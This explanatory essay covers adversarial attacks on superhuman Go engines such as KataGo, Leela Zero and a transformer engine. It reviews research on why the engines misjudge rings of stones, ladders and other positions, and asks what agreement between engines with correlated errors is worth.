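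According to Tony Wang, the person who posted the Bilibili video also appears to have used the attack by hand to beat several versions of KataGo after giving them nine handicap stones. This makes it less likely that the attack depends on some peculiarity of Pelrine's play, but it isn't evidence about whether the attack works on separately trained engines. Pelrine has learned more than one exploit from the team's adversaries. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a game in which he beat KataGo with the trick that gets it to give away two stones.

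### Ke Jie's account

In August 2026, the Chinese professional Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the strongest Go engines. Ke was one of the best players in the world when he lost all three games of his match against AlphaGo in 2017. He attributed the new wins to a bug that players exploited by pretending to be hopeless at the game, not to real strength.

念洲 quotes two examples from Ke. Ke said Shibano could now win even after giving an engine nine stones, though in 念洲's own summary Shibano receives the stones, which would be far less impressive. Ke also said that Jiang Weijie, a fellow professional, had shown him a crushing win over what Ke called an AI of the highest level. Ke wished he had known about the bug when he played AlphaGo.

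Another account of the livestream, 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), reports Ke as saying that researchers first used a very weak AI to beat strong ones, and that people then found they could do the same. That fits the history of the cyclic attack, but Ke doesn't describe a ring in either account, so he may have had other tricks in mind as well.

Ke's explanation, that the engine doesn't understand what its opponent is doing and is fooled by apparent innocence, is also misleading if taken literally. The cyclic attack looks foolish because it gives up so much of the board, but it works by producing a particular shape that the engine evaluates incorrectly. Simply playing badly doesn't work. Wang and colleagues tested programs that played random moves, filled in the edges of the board, or mirrored the opponent's moves, and none did well once KataGo had as few as four visits per move.

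Ke's remarks are useful testimony because he is well placed to recognise a real collapse by a strong engine, and because he names two professionals other than Pelrine who have caused one. They are not a measurement, because Ke didn't identify the engine that Jiang beat, its version or its settings, or give the number of attempts. If the engine was a recent KataGo, the win would show that the weakness has survived years of training on cyclic positions, but it would add no evidence about transfer.

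## What the engines have in common and which part causes the weakness

The engines vulnerable to the cyclic attack come from different teams, but most of them use convolutional neural networks, learn by playing against themselves, and train on games that rarely contain large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution caused the weakness by training an engine with a different kind of network, and the attack beat that engine too. In another experiment, a network that had learned only from human games also misjudged rings, so self-play doesn't seem to be necessary for the weakness either. The most likely main cause is therefore the rarity of rings in training games, although the type of network seems to affect how severe the weakness is.

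### How independent the engines are

If two teams write their own code, their engines are unlikely to share a programming bug, and if they also generate their own training games, neither engine can pick up mistakes from the other. But the engines may still develop the same weaknesses if they learn in the same way.

| Engine | Code | Training games | Network | Hand-made inputs | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
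| KataGo | Own | Own self-play, partly from chosen starting positions | Convolutional | Yes | AlphaZero-style, with additions |
| Leela Zero | Own | Volunteers' self-play; reportedly also games by ELF OpenGo's network | Convolutional | No | Copy of AlphaGo Zero's |
| ELF OpenGo | Own | Own self-play | Convolutional | No | Copy of AlphaZero's |
| Sai | Built on Leela Zero's | Own self-play | Convolutional | None known | AlphaZero-style |
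| FineArt | Closed | Unknown | Probably convolutional | Unknown | Probably AlphaZero-style |
| Golaxy | Closed | Unknown | Probably convolutional | Unknown | Probably AlphaZero-style |

Leela Zero is an almost exact copy of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's direct predecessor. Its final network has 40 blocks, 256 channels per layer and about 47 million parameters. (A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each point on the board.) The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked also has 40 blocks and 256 channels, with 46.6 million parameters. The two networks are nearly the same size and shape, although each team wrote its own code and trained its own network.

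The inputs differ more. Leela Zero's network receives only the last eight board positions and whose turn it is. KataGo's receives 22 features for each point and 19 for the game as a whole, such as the rules in force. KataGo's code computes some of these in advance, including whether a stone is caught in a ladder, a long zigzag chase across the board. KataGo also starts about 14% of its self-play games from chosen positions that would otherwise rarely come up.

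Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may be less independent than their separate code suggests. Leela Zero's volunteers reportedly added games played by ELF OpenGo's network to their training data after Facebook released the network in 2018. If so, Leela Zero could have picked up ELF OpenGo's mistakes about rings.

Sai is even more closely related to Leela Zero. The two share code, and Leela Zero's founder, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, co-wrote a 2019 paper on Sai. A win against Sai therefore adds little evidence beyond the wins against Leela Zero.

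Even the type of network used by the two closed engines, FineArt and Golaxy, is a guess. The web page *Vision transformer* states that all the affected engines use convolutional networks, but Tseng and colleagues say only that these two probably follow the same design principles as the others.

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are best seen as three training runs of the same recipe, and two of those runs may have shared some games. MiniGo, the other AlphaZero copy on which David Wu tried ring positions, is a fourth run.

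Leela Zero misjudges rings too, even though it has none of KataGo's hand-made inputs or extra outputs, such as the forecast of who will own each point. This rules out anything peculiar to KataGo as the cause, which is more likely to be something the engines share.

### Four candidate causes

The most specific suggestion is that convolutional networks are badly suited to judging rings. Each layer updates every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours, so information about a large group has to travel through many layers.

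Self-play may also cause the weakness. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training runs are not guaranteed to. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an engine may explore too little and settle into bad habits if it only plays an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way. If both players evaluate a ring as safe, neither will try to capture it. The ring's owner then usually wins, and these wins train the value head to rate rings as safe.

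A third explanation is that the training games contain too few rings. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is still in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years and usually makes the Go news. Handling rings badly therefore does an engine very little harm in ordinary play.

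The broadest explanation is that deep learning produces rules that work on familiar cases and fail on unusual ones. Image classifiers, for example, can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on images altered slightly to fool them. This explanation is hard to test because every strong Go engine uses deep learning.

These causes can work together. Self-play may keep rings rare, and a network that has difficulty representing rings would need more examples of them than most networks would.

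### Wu's double-counting hypothesis

David Wu has proposed a way that a convolutional network could misjudge a ring. To tell whether a group is in danger, an engine needs to estimate the number of liberties, which are the empty points next to the group. The correct method is to count each of these points once, but a convolutional layer can't process a large group all at once. Wu compares the network to a game of telephone, in which each point can pass information only to its neighbours.

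A simple solution is for each stone to pass along a running total of liberties. Suppose a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own to the north. It passes a total of four to its western neighbour. Totals travel from west to east in the same way.

In symbols, let $e_s$ be the number of empty points next to stone $s$, and let $m^{(k)}_{s\to t}$ be the total that $s$ passes to its neighbour $t$ at step $k$. The rule is

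$$m^{(k+1)}_{s\to t} = e_s + \sum_{u \in N(s),\; u\neq t} m^{(k)}_{u\to s}$$

where $N(s)$ is the set of stones in the same group directly next to $s$, and all the totals start at zero. A stone leaves out whatever $t$ has just passed to it, so totals never go straight back the way they came.

This works for any group that branches like a tree. The totals stop growing once they have crossed the group, and each stone can add up what it has received to get the number of liberties. (The network also needs a small correction for empty points that touch the group in more than one place.)

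In a ring, the totals never reach an end. If a ring of 20 stones has six liberties, the total travelling clockwise has gone all the way round after 20 steps and includes all six. So does the total travelling anticlockwise, so a stone that adds the two gets at least 12. After 40 steps, it gets at least 24. A network with 40 blocks has about 80 convolutional layers, enough for the totals to go round several times.

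An engine that estimates a ring has 24 liberties when it has six has no reason to defend it. This fits KataGo's behaviour, since it typically does not respond to the threat until just before the capture.

To avoid the error, the network would have to track where each liberty came from or which parts of the ring it had already counted, which takes more capacity and is harder to learn. Wu argues that training puts little pressure on the network to learn this method when the simple one works in more than 99.9% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they appear constantly in the training data and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

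The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from editing positions. Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and broke the ring without freeing the group inside it. KataGo then judged them correctly. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside or shared with the group inside.

The post's author doubted that miscounting could fully explain the weakness, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that his hypothesis predicts KataGo's success on those problems, because they contain no large ring.

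The edited positions show that the closed loop matters, but not that the network counts liberties twice. Any method that fails on loops would give the same result. Wu was over 70% confident that his account is broadly right, or at least that convolution and a lack of examples are the main reasons for the weakness. A stricter test would keep the number of liberties fixed and vary the length of the ring. If the network recounts liberties as it goes around the ring, short rings should produce larger errors than long ones, except when they are small enough for the network to recognize as a whole.

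There is also evidence that convolutional networks can learn to judge at least some rings. The adversary's network is convolutional, with only six blocks and about a million parameters, yet it judges the rings in its games well enough to capture them. Its training games were full of rings, while KataGo's had almost none. The adversary may have learned only the shapes it plays most often, but its success suggests that training data matters more than any fixed limit on what convolution can do.

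### What happens inside KataGo's network

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error in KataGo's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They used three pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one without. One pair was built by hand, another came from a game between a team member and KataGo, and the third was adapted from one of the adversary's games. In each pair, changing or moving one or two stones broke the ring without affecting the best move, which groups were alive or who was winning.

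The team also compared nine versions of KataGo's 40-block network from different points in its training, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. It ran all nine without search so that the results reflected only the network's output.

On a ring position from a real game, the last version differed little from the June 2022 network up to about layer 11. The difference then grew gradually and became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. Training on rings had therefore mostly changed the later layers, which suggests the misjudgement arises there.

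Layer 26 gave the clearest result. Two or three of its 256 channels differed across the whole board between the June 2022 network and the last version. The same channels stood out when the team compared the June 2022 network's activations with and without the ring. When the ring was safe either way, the difference was fainter. As a control, the team changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

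The channels clearly respond to something about these positions, but the error may start elsewhere. Since the larger changes began several layers earlier, Wang and colleagues suggest that layer 26 may only show the effects most strongly. The channels might even represent who is winning. Breaking the ring greatly changes KataGo's estimate of who is winning, and because that estimate concerns the whole game, it could plausibly show up across the whole board. A count of one group's liberties would more naturally appear around that group.

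The team did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed, so the result is a correlation. It also comes from only three pairs of positions and a control. The result narrows down where to look for the error but doesn't confirm that the network counts liberties twice.

### Replacing the convolutional network

In February 2023, Tony Wang wrote that his team was wondering whether the weakness came from convolutional networks or from AlphaZero-style training. Wu said in the same discussion that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go. Tseng and colleagues then built a Go engine that uses a transformer.

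A transformer divides its input into pieces and uses attention, a mechanism that lets each piece draw on information from any other within a single layer. The vision transformer, a version designed for images, suits a Go board well. The team padded the board to 20 by 20 points and divided it into 100 squares of two by two. Distant parts of a ring could then exchange information directly instead of through a long chain of neighbours.

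The final network had 16 layers and about 29 million parameters. The team kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and training procedure, so that the main difference was the part of the network in between.

They also trained it only on games played by transformers. They began with a 4-layer network, used its games to start training an 8-layer one, and then used games from both to start training the 16-layer one. This took the equivalent of 563 V100 GPU-days, a few per cent of the computation used to train the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked.

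Training on KataGo's games would have produced a stronger engine. A separate 16-layer transformer that the team trained this way was an estimated 277 Elo points stronger at 300 visits. But those games could also have passed on KataGo's misjudgement of rings, and the team would then have learned little about the type of network.

#### How strong the transformer engine is

The team estimated the transformer engine's rating from matches against KataGo networks. With 32,768 visits, the estimate was 3,863, just below the highest rating any human had reached on the same scale, 3,877. With 65,536 visits, it rose to 3,974, which would make the engine slightly superhuman.

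The team then ran the engine on the public server KGS at 65,536 visits. To make it respond faster, they split its search into 64 parallel threads, which weakened its play slightly and lowered its estimated strength to 3,848. It played 1,000 ranked games, mostly against people who received one to six handicap stones, and reached ninth place on the server. Strong professionals rarely play there, so this mainly shows that the engine was much better than strong amateurs.

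The team therefore also paid two professionals to play it. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, in a game with 90 minutes per player. It lost one game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after misplaying the opening, then won a rematch. Both games against Li were much faster, with five minutes per player plus overtime.

Three games can't establish a rating, but they fit the estimate of roughly top-human strength. The transformer engine is still far weaker than KataGo is with a comparable amount of search. A much stronger transformer might have learned to judge rings, but the vulnerability appeared early in this one's training and showed no sign of declining as it improved.

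#### How it fared against the attack

The unchanged adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer engine at 512 visits, close to its win rate against ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the transformer for the equivalent of 409 GPU-days, raising the transformer's search from 1 visit to 2,048. The fine-tuned adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the most the transformer had used during fine-tuning.

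The fine-tuned adversary still wins by capturing rings, though it tends to fill the board with stones and keep the group inside the ring small. In one game described in *Vision transformer*, the adversary had placed its bait in the centre by move 49, and the engine completed a ring around it at move 248. The engine captured the bait, but the adversary built a new group in the empty space. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

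Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer engine by hand at the same settings it used on KGS. He set up a loose square group by move 56, then surrounded the ring while giving his own outer groups plenty of liberties. To escape, the engine would have had to detect the danger early. By move 208 it could no longer escape, and it resigned after 244 moves. This was the easiest of the four attacks that Pelrine copied for Tseng and colleagues.

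The original adversary took about four times as much computation to train as the transformer, though the fine-tuning took less. The experiment therefore shows that the transformer has the weakness, but not that an attacker starting from scratch could have found it with little computation.

In a simpler test without the adversary, the team set up a ring on an 11 by 11 board in a position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer engine estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%, averaged over ten trials. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The transformer therefore makes the same kind of mistake as KataGo, specifically when the ring is closed. More search helped here, lowering the estimate for the original position to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

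#### What the result says about convolution

As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a 10-block convolutional network with similar settings. The adversary they had fine-tuned against the transformer was also highly effective against this network, so the attack didn't depend on anything specific to transformers.

The control network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. The team took this as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength. Each kind of network was trained only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

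Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness. The experiment shows only that an engine can have the weakness without convolution. Wu could still be right about how convolutional networks fail, because the two kinds of network could make the same mistake for different reasons.

They could also share a more general version of Wu's mechanism. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that programmers often make a similar error when they write code to explore connected points. If the code doesn't record which points it has visited, it works on branching shapes but fails on loops. Keeping that record takes extra memory, so the faulty method is simpler. A transformer can connect distant points directly, but it may still learn the simpler method if that works in nearly all its training games.

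The transformer also has fewer layers than KataGo's 40-block network has blocks, so it may be too shallow to work out the status of a ring. Tseng and colleagues argue that if depth were the problem, the transformer should do better on small boards, where there is less to process. But it remained highly vulnerable on 13 by 13 boards and also misjudged the 11 by 11 position. They think a few extra layers would make little difference, but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

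### A hybrid network that learned from human games

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding some attention to a convolutional network can help considerably. It introduces ResTNet, which alternates between convolutional and transformer blocks. Convolution is meant to pick out local patterns, and attention is meant to relate them across the board.

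One experiment on full-size Go compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with a hybrid in which three of the ten were transformer blocks. To save computation, both networks learned from a million games between strong human players on the Go server Tygem instead of from self-play.

The team tested the two networks on 24 of the games Wang and colleagues had published, all of which contained rings. They first had each network predict who would own the ring's points at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid.

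A completely wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, while always predicting 0, which represents complete uncertainty, gives an error of 1. The convolutional network's predictions were therefore confidently wrong much of the time. The hybrid's average error was far lower, but still about the same as always predicting 0. This average could result from predictions that were right about most rings and badly wrong about roughly a quarter of them.

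The match results fit this reading. Starting from positions in the same 24 games where a ring was already on the board, each network played the cyclic adversary 30 times per position, for 720 games in all. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of these games and the hybrid lost 23.91%.

The comparison suggests that the type of network matters, since both networks learned from the same games. But Ju and colleagues used the existing adversary instead of training a new one against the hybrid. This is a serious limitation, because other engines have resisted an existing adversary and then lost to a new one. The transformer engine lost only 2.5% of its games before Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary and 78% afterwards, although the later games used more search. The two transfer rates aren't directly comparable, because the transformer's games began from an empty board and the hybrid's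 began with the ring in place.

The convolutional network's results may be more important than the hybrid's. It never played against itself in training, yet it was confidently wrong about rings in the same way as KataGo, so self-play can't be necessary for the misjudgement. It learned from games played by people who can see when a ring is in danger, but rings are rare in human games too, and the network evidently didn't learn to judge them.

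This evidence is also limited because the network was much weaker than the engines in the main experiments. Ju and colleagues measured its strength against small 10-block versions of KataGo, and it won 53.6% of games. A weak network might lose some of the ring positions through ordinary bad play. Bad play is a weaker explanation for its errors in predicting who would own the rings, but a stronger network trained on human games might make fewer of these errors.

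### Why a few more rings don't solve the problem

If rarity is the main cause, adding rings to the training games should help, and at first it did. Two months after KataGo's developers started adding them, Wu reported dramatic changes in how the network judged many ring positions. The developers later added more varied examples, and eventually a few tenths of a per cent of self-play games started from such positions.

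By May 2024, KataGo had been training on rings for almost a year and a half. Tseng and colleagues still needed only 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning to produce an adversary that beat that month's network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The new adversary used a longer and larger ring than the original adversary's.

A few tenths of a per cent may be too little. But new versions of the attack still worked in Tseng and colleagues' nine-round experiment, where cyclic adversaries supplied 18% of the training games, so the number of rings in training can't be the only thing that matters.

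A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* similarly predicted in 2023 that a network that can't represent rings in general might learn to guard against them in one corner of the board. The adversary would then move to another corner, and the network would forget the first defense while learning the next. The nine-round experiment only partly matched this prediction. The rings did move and change shape, but the engine retained what it had learned, accumulating special cases instead of learning a general rule.

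Training against a wider variety of opponents might force an engine to learn the general rule. In population-based training, an engine plays against many different opponents instead of only copies of itself. DeepMind used this method to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, and trained some of the players specifically to find weaknesses in the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that population-based training may produce more robust engines than self-play, though it requires more computation. They also point to methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego, which aim more directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit.

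Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues tried these methods on Go. The nine-round experiment used only one adversary at a time, yet training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much as training the engine to resist them. Population-based training would probably need a way to find new attacks with much less compute before it could cover enough kinds of ring to test whether the general rule emerges.

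## Other failures that engines share and failures that they do not

Besides the cyclic blind spot, engines from different teams have misread ladders, overlooked the capture of very large groups and misplayed an opening known as the flying dagger. A few other failures have appeared in only one or two engines, but researchers have seldom reported testing other engines for them. Most of the evidence shows that engines make the same kind of mistake, but rarely that they make it in the same positions, which matters more for whether one engine can catch another's errors.

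### Ladders and very large groups

In a ladder, one player chases a group that has a single way to escape. The defender adds a stone, the attacker blocks, and the same situation repeats one step further along a diagonal. The group dies if it runs into the edge of the board or the attacker's stones, but if it reaches a friendly stone, it escapes and leaves the attacker with weak stones all along the path. The chase can last dozens of moves, so the outcome may depend on one stone in the opposite corner.

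Beginners learn to read ladders early because each side has only one sensible move at every step. Wang and colleagues, drawing largely on discussions with David Wu, report that many different engines nevertheless misjudge them, mostly early in training or with little search, but sometimes even with thousands of visits per move. Ju and colleagues note that the ELF OpenGo team had described the problem in 2019.

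Ju and colleagues also measured ladder recognition in the two networks they trained on human games. The convolutional network was 59% accurate and the hybrid network 80%. As with rings, a network can therefore be weak at recognising ladders without ever playing against itself.

Rarity is less likely to explain failures with ladders, which come up far more often than large rings. The two problems may still be related, because judging either one means following a chain of stones across much of the board.

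KataGo mostly avoids misreading ladders because ordinary code works them out and gives the network the result. The transformer engine that Tseng and colleagues trained received the same inputs, so it can't show whether a transformer would learn to read ladders without them.

Engines also occasionally miss that a very large group can be captured within a move or two. Wang and colleagues say the known cases involved slightly unusual positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly. They don't name the engines or count the cases, so the evidence is weaker than for ladders.

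KataGo's code gives its network liberty counts to reduce these errors, but the network still misjudges rings. The ring error may therefore involve more than miscounting, or the counts may help only when the group is almost out of liberties and cannot be saved.

### The flying dagger

Go players have worked out standard sequences of moves for the corners, called joseki. The flying dagger, associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, is among the most complicated. Some of its variations require unusual moves, and a player who misses one falls behind.

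Early versions of KataGo played this opening badly. Its developers corrected the weakness by adding a large collection of variations to its training. Wang and colleagues say that other engines still play some variations poorly, but don't name them.

The transformer engine is a clearer case because its training included neither KataGo's games nor the added variations, so any weakness in this opening must be its own. Ryan Li, the professional who won one of his two games against it, started the flying dagger as Black at move 8.

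According to *Vision transformer*, which draws partly on KataGo's analysis, the engine had made several small errors by move 33. It made a more serious one at move 34, when it failed to capture a single black stone, and made further mistakes at moves 36 and 38. By move 61, Li had a considerable lead. He played accurately from then on, and the engine resigned after 209 moves.

Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch. The engine, now playing Black, gave him a chance to start it at move 11. He chose a simpler sequence and lost by four points.

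One game can't show how often the engine would misplay the flying dagger opening. The failure also differs from the cyclic one because the flying dagger is notoriously difficult for people too, whereas a beginner can see how to save a ring of stones. Engines may all misplay the opening because it is hard, without sharing a particular flaw in how they judge positions.

### Stones that should make no difference

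Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for mistakes that even a weak player could recognise. They took positions from real games and added one or two pointless stones, such as a stone inside territory that clearly belonged to one side. They then checked whether the engine's evaluation or choice of move became badly wrong.

The researchers tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, another AlphaZero-style engine. As the examiner that decided what was correct, they used KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits and gave it the best move from the original position as a hint. They allowed only added stones that changed the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by at most 10 percentage points. An evaluation counted as wrong if it differed from the examiner's by at least 50 points, and a move counted as losing if it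 lowered the winning chances by at least 50 points.

The table gives the results for the four networks playing without search, over 99 games. The numbers of positions are averages per game.

| Network | Games with a wrong evaluation | Positions checked | Games with a losing move | Positions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 6,152 | 92% | 128,228 |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 37,533 | 97% | 17,218 |
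| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 11,108 | 97% | 16,387 |
| CGI | 100% | 40 | 96% | 16,495 |

These percentages are the share of games in which a search found an altered position that fooled the network, not the share of positions the network got wrong. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions, and the search stopped at the first one that worked. Losing moves were therefore rare among the altered positions, even though nearly every game contained at least one position that produced them.

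Search made KataGo harder to fool. In a set of 19 games, the attack found a wrong evaluation in 58% and a losing move in 68% when KataGo used 50 visits, compared with 100% for both without search. Lan and colleagues didn't test the other three engines with search.

They also searched for positions separately for each engine and didn't test one engine's positions on the others. But the number of positions checked gives indirect evidence of a difference between engines. The search works backwards through each game in roughly the same order for every engine. It checked an average of only 40 positions to find a wrong evaluation by CGI's network, but more than 37,000 for Leela Zero's. So in at least some games, Leela Zero's network almost certainly gave a correct evaluation of the position that CGI's network evaluated wrongly.

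The method also excludes the errors most relevant to agreement between engines. If the examiner also misjudged an altered position, Lan and colleagues could not recognise the mistake and didn't count it. For example, their results would not include a ring that KataGo misjudges even after 800 visits.

The engines may still fail for a common reason. Lan and colleagues found that the networks often relied too heavily on the most recent move, which the added stones replaced. They averaged KataGo's choice of move with its choice when the same stones appeared in a different order. On the 19 games, this reduced the one-stone attack's success rate against KataGo's moves from 84% to 58%, and the two-stone attack's from 100% to 89%. Networks that take recent moves as input could share this weakness and still fail in different positions.

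Three amateur players reviewed 100 examples to check that the mistakes were as obvious as intended. They quickly confirmed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of them. They also recognised all the losing moves by networks without search, but only 70% of those by engines that searched.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, because the move history implies that the engine has just chosen to play a pointless stone. An attacker who could force such a move could make the engine resign instead. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the results as a way to win games, but the networks still misjudge the positions.

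Wang and colleagues built an artificial position that Black can always win by reconnecting his stones whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. They suggest that other engines would struggle too, but report results only for KataGo.

### Ending the game at the wrong time

At about the same time as Wang and colleagues, a DeepMind team used a similar method to attack a different engine. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained their own replica of AlphaZero and then a second program to beat it. Wang and colleagues report that, in a 2022 version of the paper, the attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. They estimate that the replica at 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman.

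The 2020 version describes an attack based on passing. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed. The replica had predicted a win for itself, but the attacker won under computer scoring, which leaves dead stones on the board unless a player has captured them. Human players would have removed those stones and given the replica the win.

The replica's search did little to prevent this. Its policy head gave passing such a low probability that the search didn't consider it until the very end of the game. By then, the value head rated passing as a certain win. In one case, further search lowered the estimate to 23%, but the engine still passed because that move had already received so many visits. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the replica had seen boards like this only at the start of its training, and that later training erased what it had learned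 from them.

This resembles the attack that got KataGo to pass too early and looks nothing like the capture of a ring. But Timbers and colleagues show only a final board, without the moves that led to it, and the win rates come from the later version. This is too little to establish whether the exploit was the same as the one used against KataGo, or whether the later attacker won in the same way.

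The passing attack against KataGo took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple patch stops the attack by letting KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie in territory that the opponent could not take even if KataGo passed for the rest of the game. The rule works outside the network, so other engines could adopt it without retraining.

The networks still have the weakness when the rule is off. Tseng and colleagues turned the rule on whenever they trained an adversary against a victim with fewer than 100 visits, so that the adversary wouldn't just learn to win by passing.

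Lan and colleagues argue that the passing attack doesn't really beat KataGo, because KataGo would win under the usual human scoring rules. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo was trained and configured to use the computer rules. Its losing mistake under those rules was about when to stop playing and is little evidence of whether KataGo can identify which groups are alive.

### The gift attack

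The gift attack also depends on a rule, the one against repeating an earlier board. The attack gets KataGo to give away two stones. The rule then stops KataGo from capturing back, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with this rule, and its network has an input that marks the forbidden moves. Giving up the stones wouldn't help KataGo even if it could capture back.

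Tseng and colleagues found the attack against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had been trained on cyclic positions. Wu found that older networks misjudge the same positions, which is evidence that this training did not create the weakness. He thinks the adversary is probably just very specialised in setting up these positions against the December 2023 network.

The gift adversary won no games against the transformer engine, even when that engine had only 4 visits, but this doesn't rule out that the engine shares the weakness. Tseng and colleagues report no matches between this adversary and Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

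More search protects KataGo much better here than against the cyclic attack. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits. Kellin Pelrine reproduced the trick by hand against the December 2023 network with a single visit, but failed at 256 and 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that this is because the danger is always only a few moves away. The attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to accept it and doesn't search far enough to see the result. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so the attacker can make the capture too distant for even a longer search to find.

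### KataGo's training on cyclic positions

Training an engine on known failures can also make its errors differ from those of other engines. When Wu began adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, he chose them by hand from the adversary's games. He spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. KataGo's networks of different sizes all improved at about the same rate for a given amount of training data.

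By May 2023, this training had almost stopped the original adversary. The fine-tuned version won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits but only 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. In the published example, it had moved the ring from a corner to the middle of one side.

The same thing happened in 2024. In February, Wu added positions from the gift adversary and from a new cyclic adversary that Tseng and colleagues had trained. The May 2024 network resisted both. At 4,096 visits, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell to 3%, from 65% against the December 2023 network. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of its games at 512 visits, won none of 200.

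Even so, Tseng and colleagues' next cyclic adversary, which used a larger ring, won 56% of its games against this network at 65,536 visits. Fine-tuning the adversary took less than 1% of the computation used to train the network, or about 9% including all its earlier training.

Pelrine found this version of the attack fairly easy to copy. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The adversary trained specifically against that network uses a more intricate shape, and he needed more than 20 attempts to win with that shape at 512 visits.

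The May 2024 network is the newest in these experiments. KataGo's developers began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that same month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test it because they would have had to modify their software further to run it. Their results therefore don't show how vulnerable KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks are.

Leela Zero's final network dates from February 2021, before anyone published the cyclic attack, so unlike KataGo, it has had no training against that attack. The two engines therefore probably disagree now about some rings that both would once have misjudged. They may still misjudge, in the same way, rings unlike those in KataGo's training.

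### Which errors engines tend to share

Engines seem most likely to share an error when their usual training does little to correct it. Large rings rarely appear in self-play, and the replica of AlphaZero may have trained on few boards full of uncaptured dead stones after it learned to play well. The flying dagger requires unusual moves that an engine may seldom try. Ladders are more common, but reading them requires a long, exact calculation that networks often fail to learn.

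KataGo's history supports this explanation. Its developers had to add code for ladders and liberties, and special positions for the flying dagger and rings. The transformer engine kept the code but not the special positions, and it had trouble with both the flying dagger and rings. A new engine trained in the usual way will probably have these weaknesses too, unless its developers know to look for them.

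The exact way to trigger an error seems to depend more on the engine, as the gift adversary's narrow success suggests. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained began its games by passing several times. When it played Black, this worked only because a KataGo setting stopped the engine from passing in reply and winning immediately. Other engines could misjudge the same ring without being vulnerable to that opening.

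Some evidence suggests that engines fail on the same ring positions, because Wu gave similar positions to several engines and all of them made the same mistake. The evidence on ladders, large groups and the flying dagger doesn't include such a comparison. If two engines each misjudged a tenth of all ladders, they might misjudge the same ladders or entirely different ones.

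## What agreement is worth when errors are correlated

If two engines each misjudge one position in 1,000 and their errors are independent, they will both misjudge only one position in a million. But engines trained by similar methods tend to misjudge the same positions, and even one rare class of these can make shared errors hundreds of times more common. Agreement between the engines may still be reliable on average in ordinary games, but it is much weaker evidence when an opponent can choose which positions arise.

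### The independence calculation

Suppose two engines judge who is winning. There are only two possible answers, so the engines agree whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent and each has an error rate of 0.001, the chance that both are wrong is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. They disagree on about 0.2% of positions and are both right on almost all the rest, so about one in a million agreed verdicts is wrong.

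Engineers once hoped for the same benefit in safety-critical software. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a nuclear protection system with two separately written programs, either of which can shut the reactor down, so the system fails only if both programs fail on the same occasion. If each program failed once in 1,000 occasions and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million occasions.

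Testing could hardly establish such a low rate directly. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure. By the same calculation, a rate of at most one in a million requires about 4.6 million trials.

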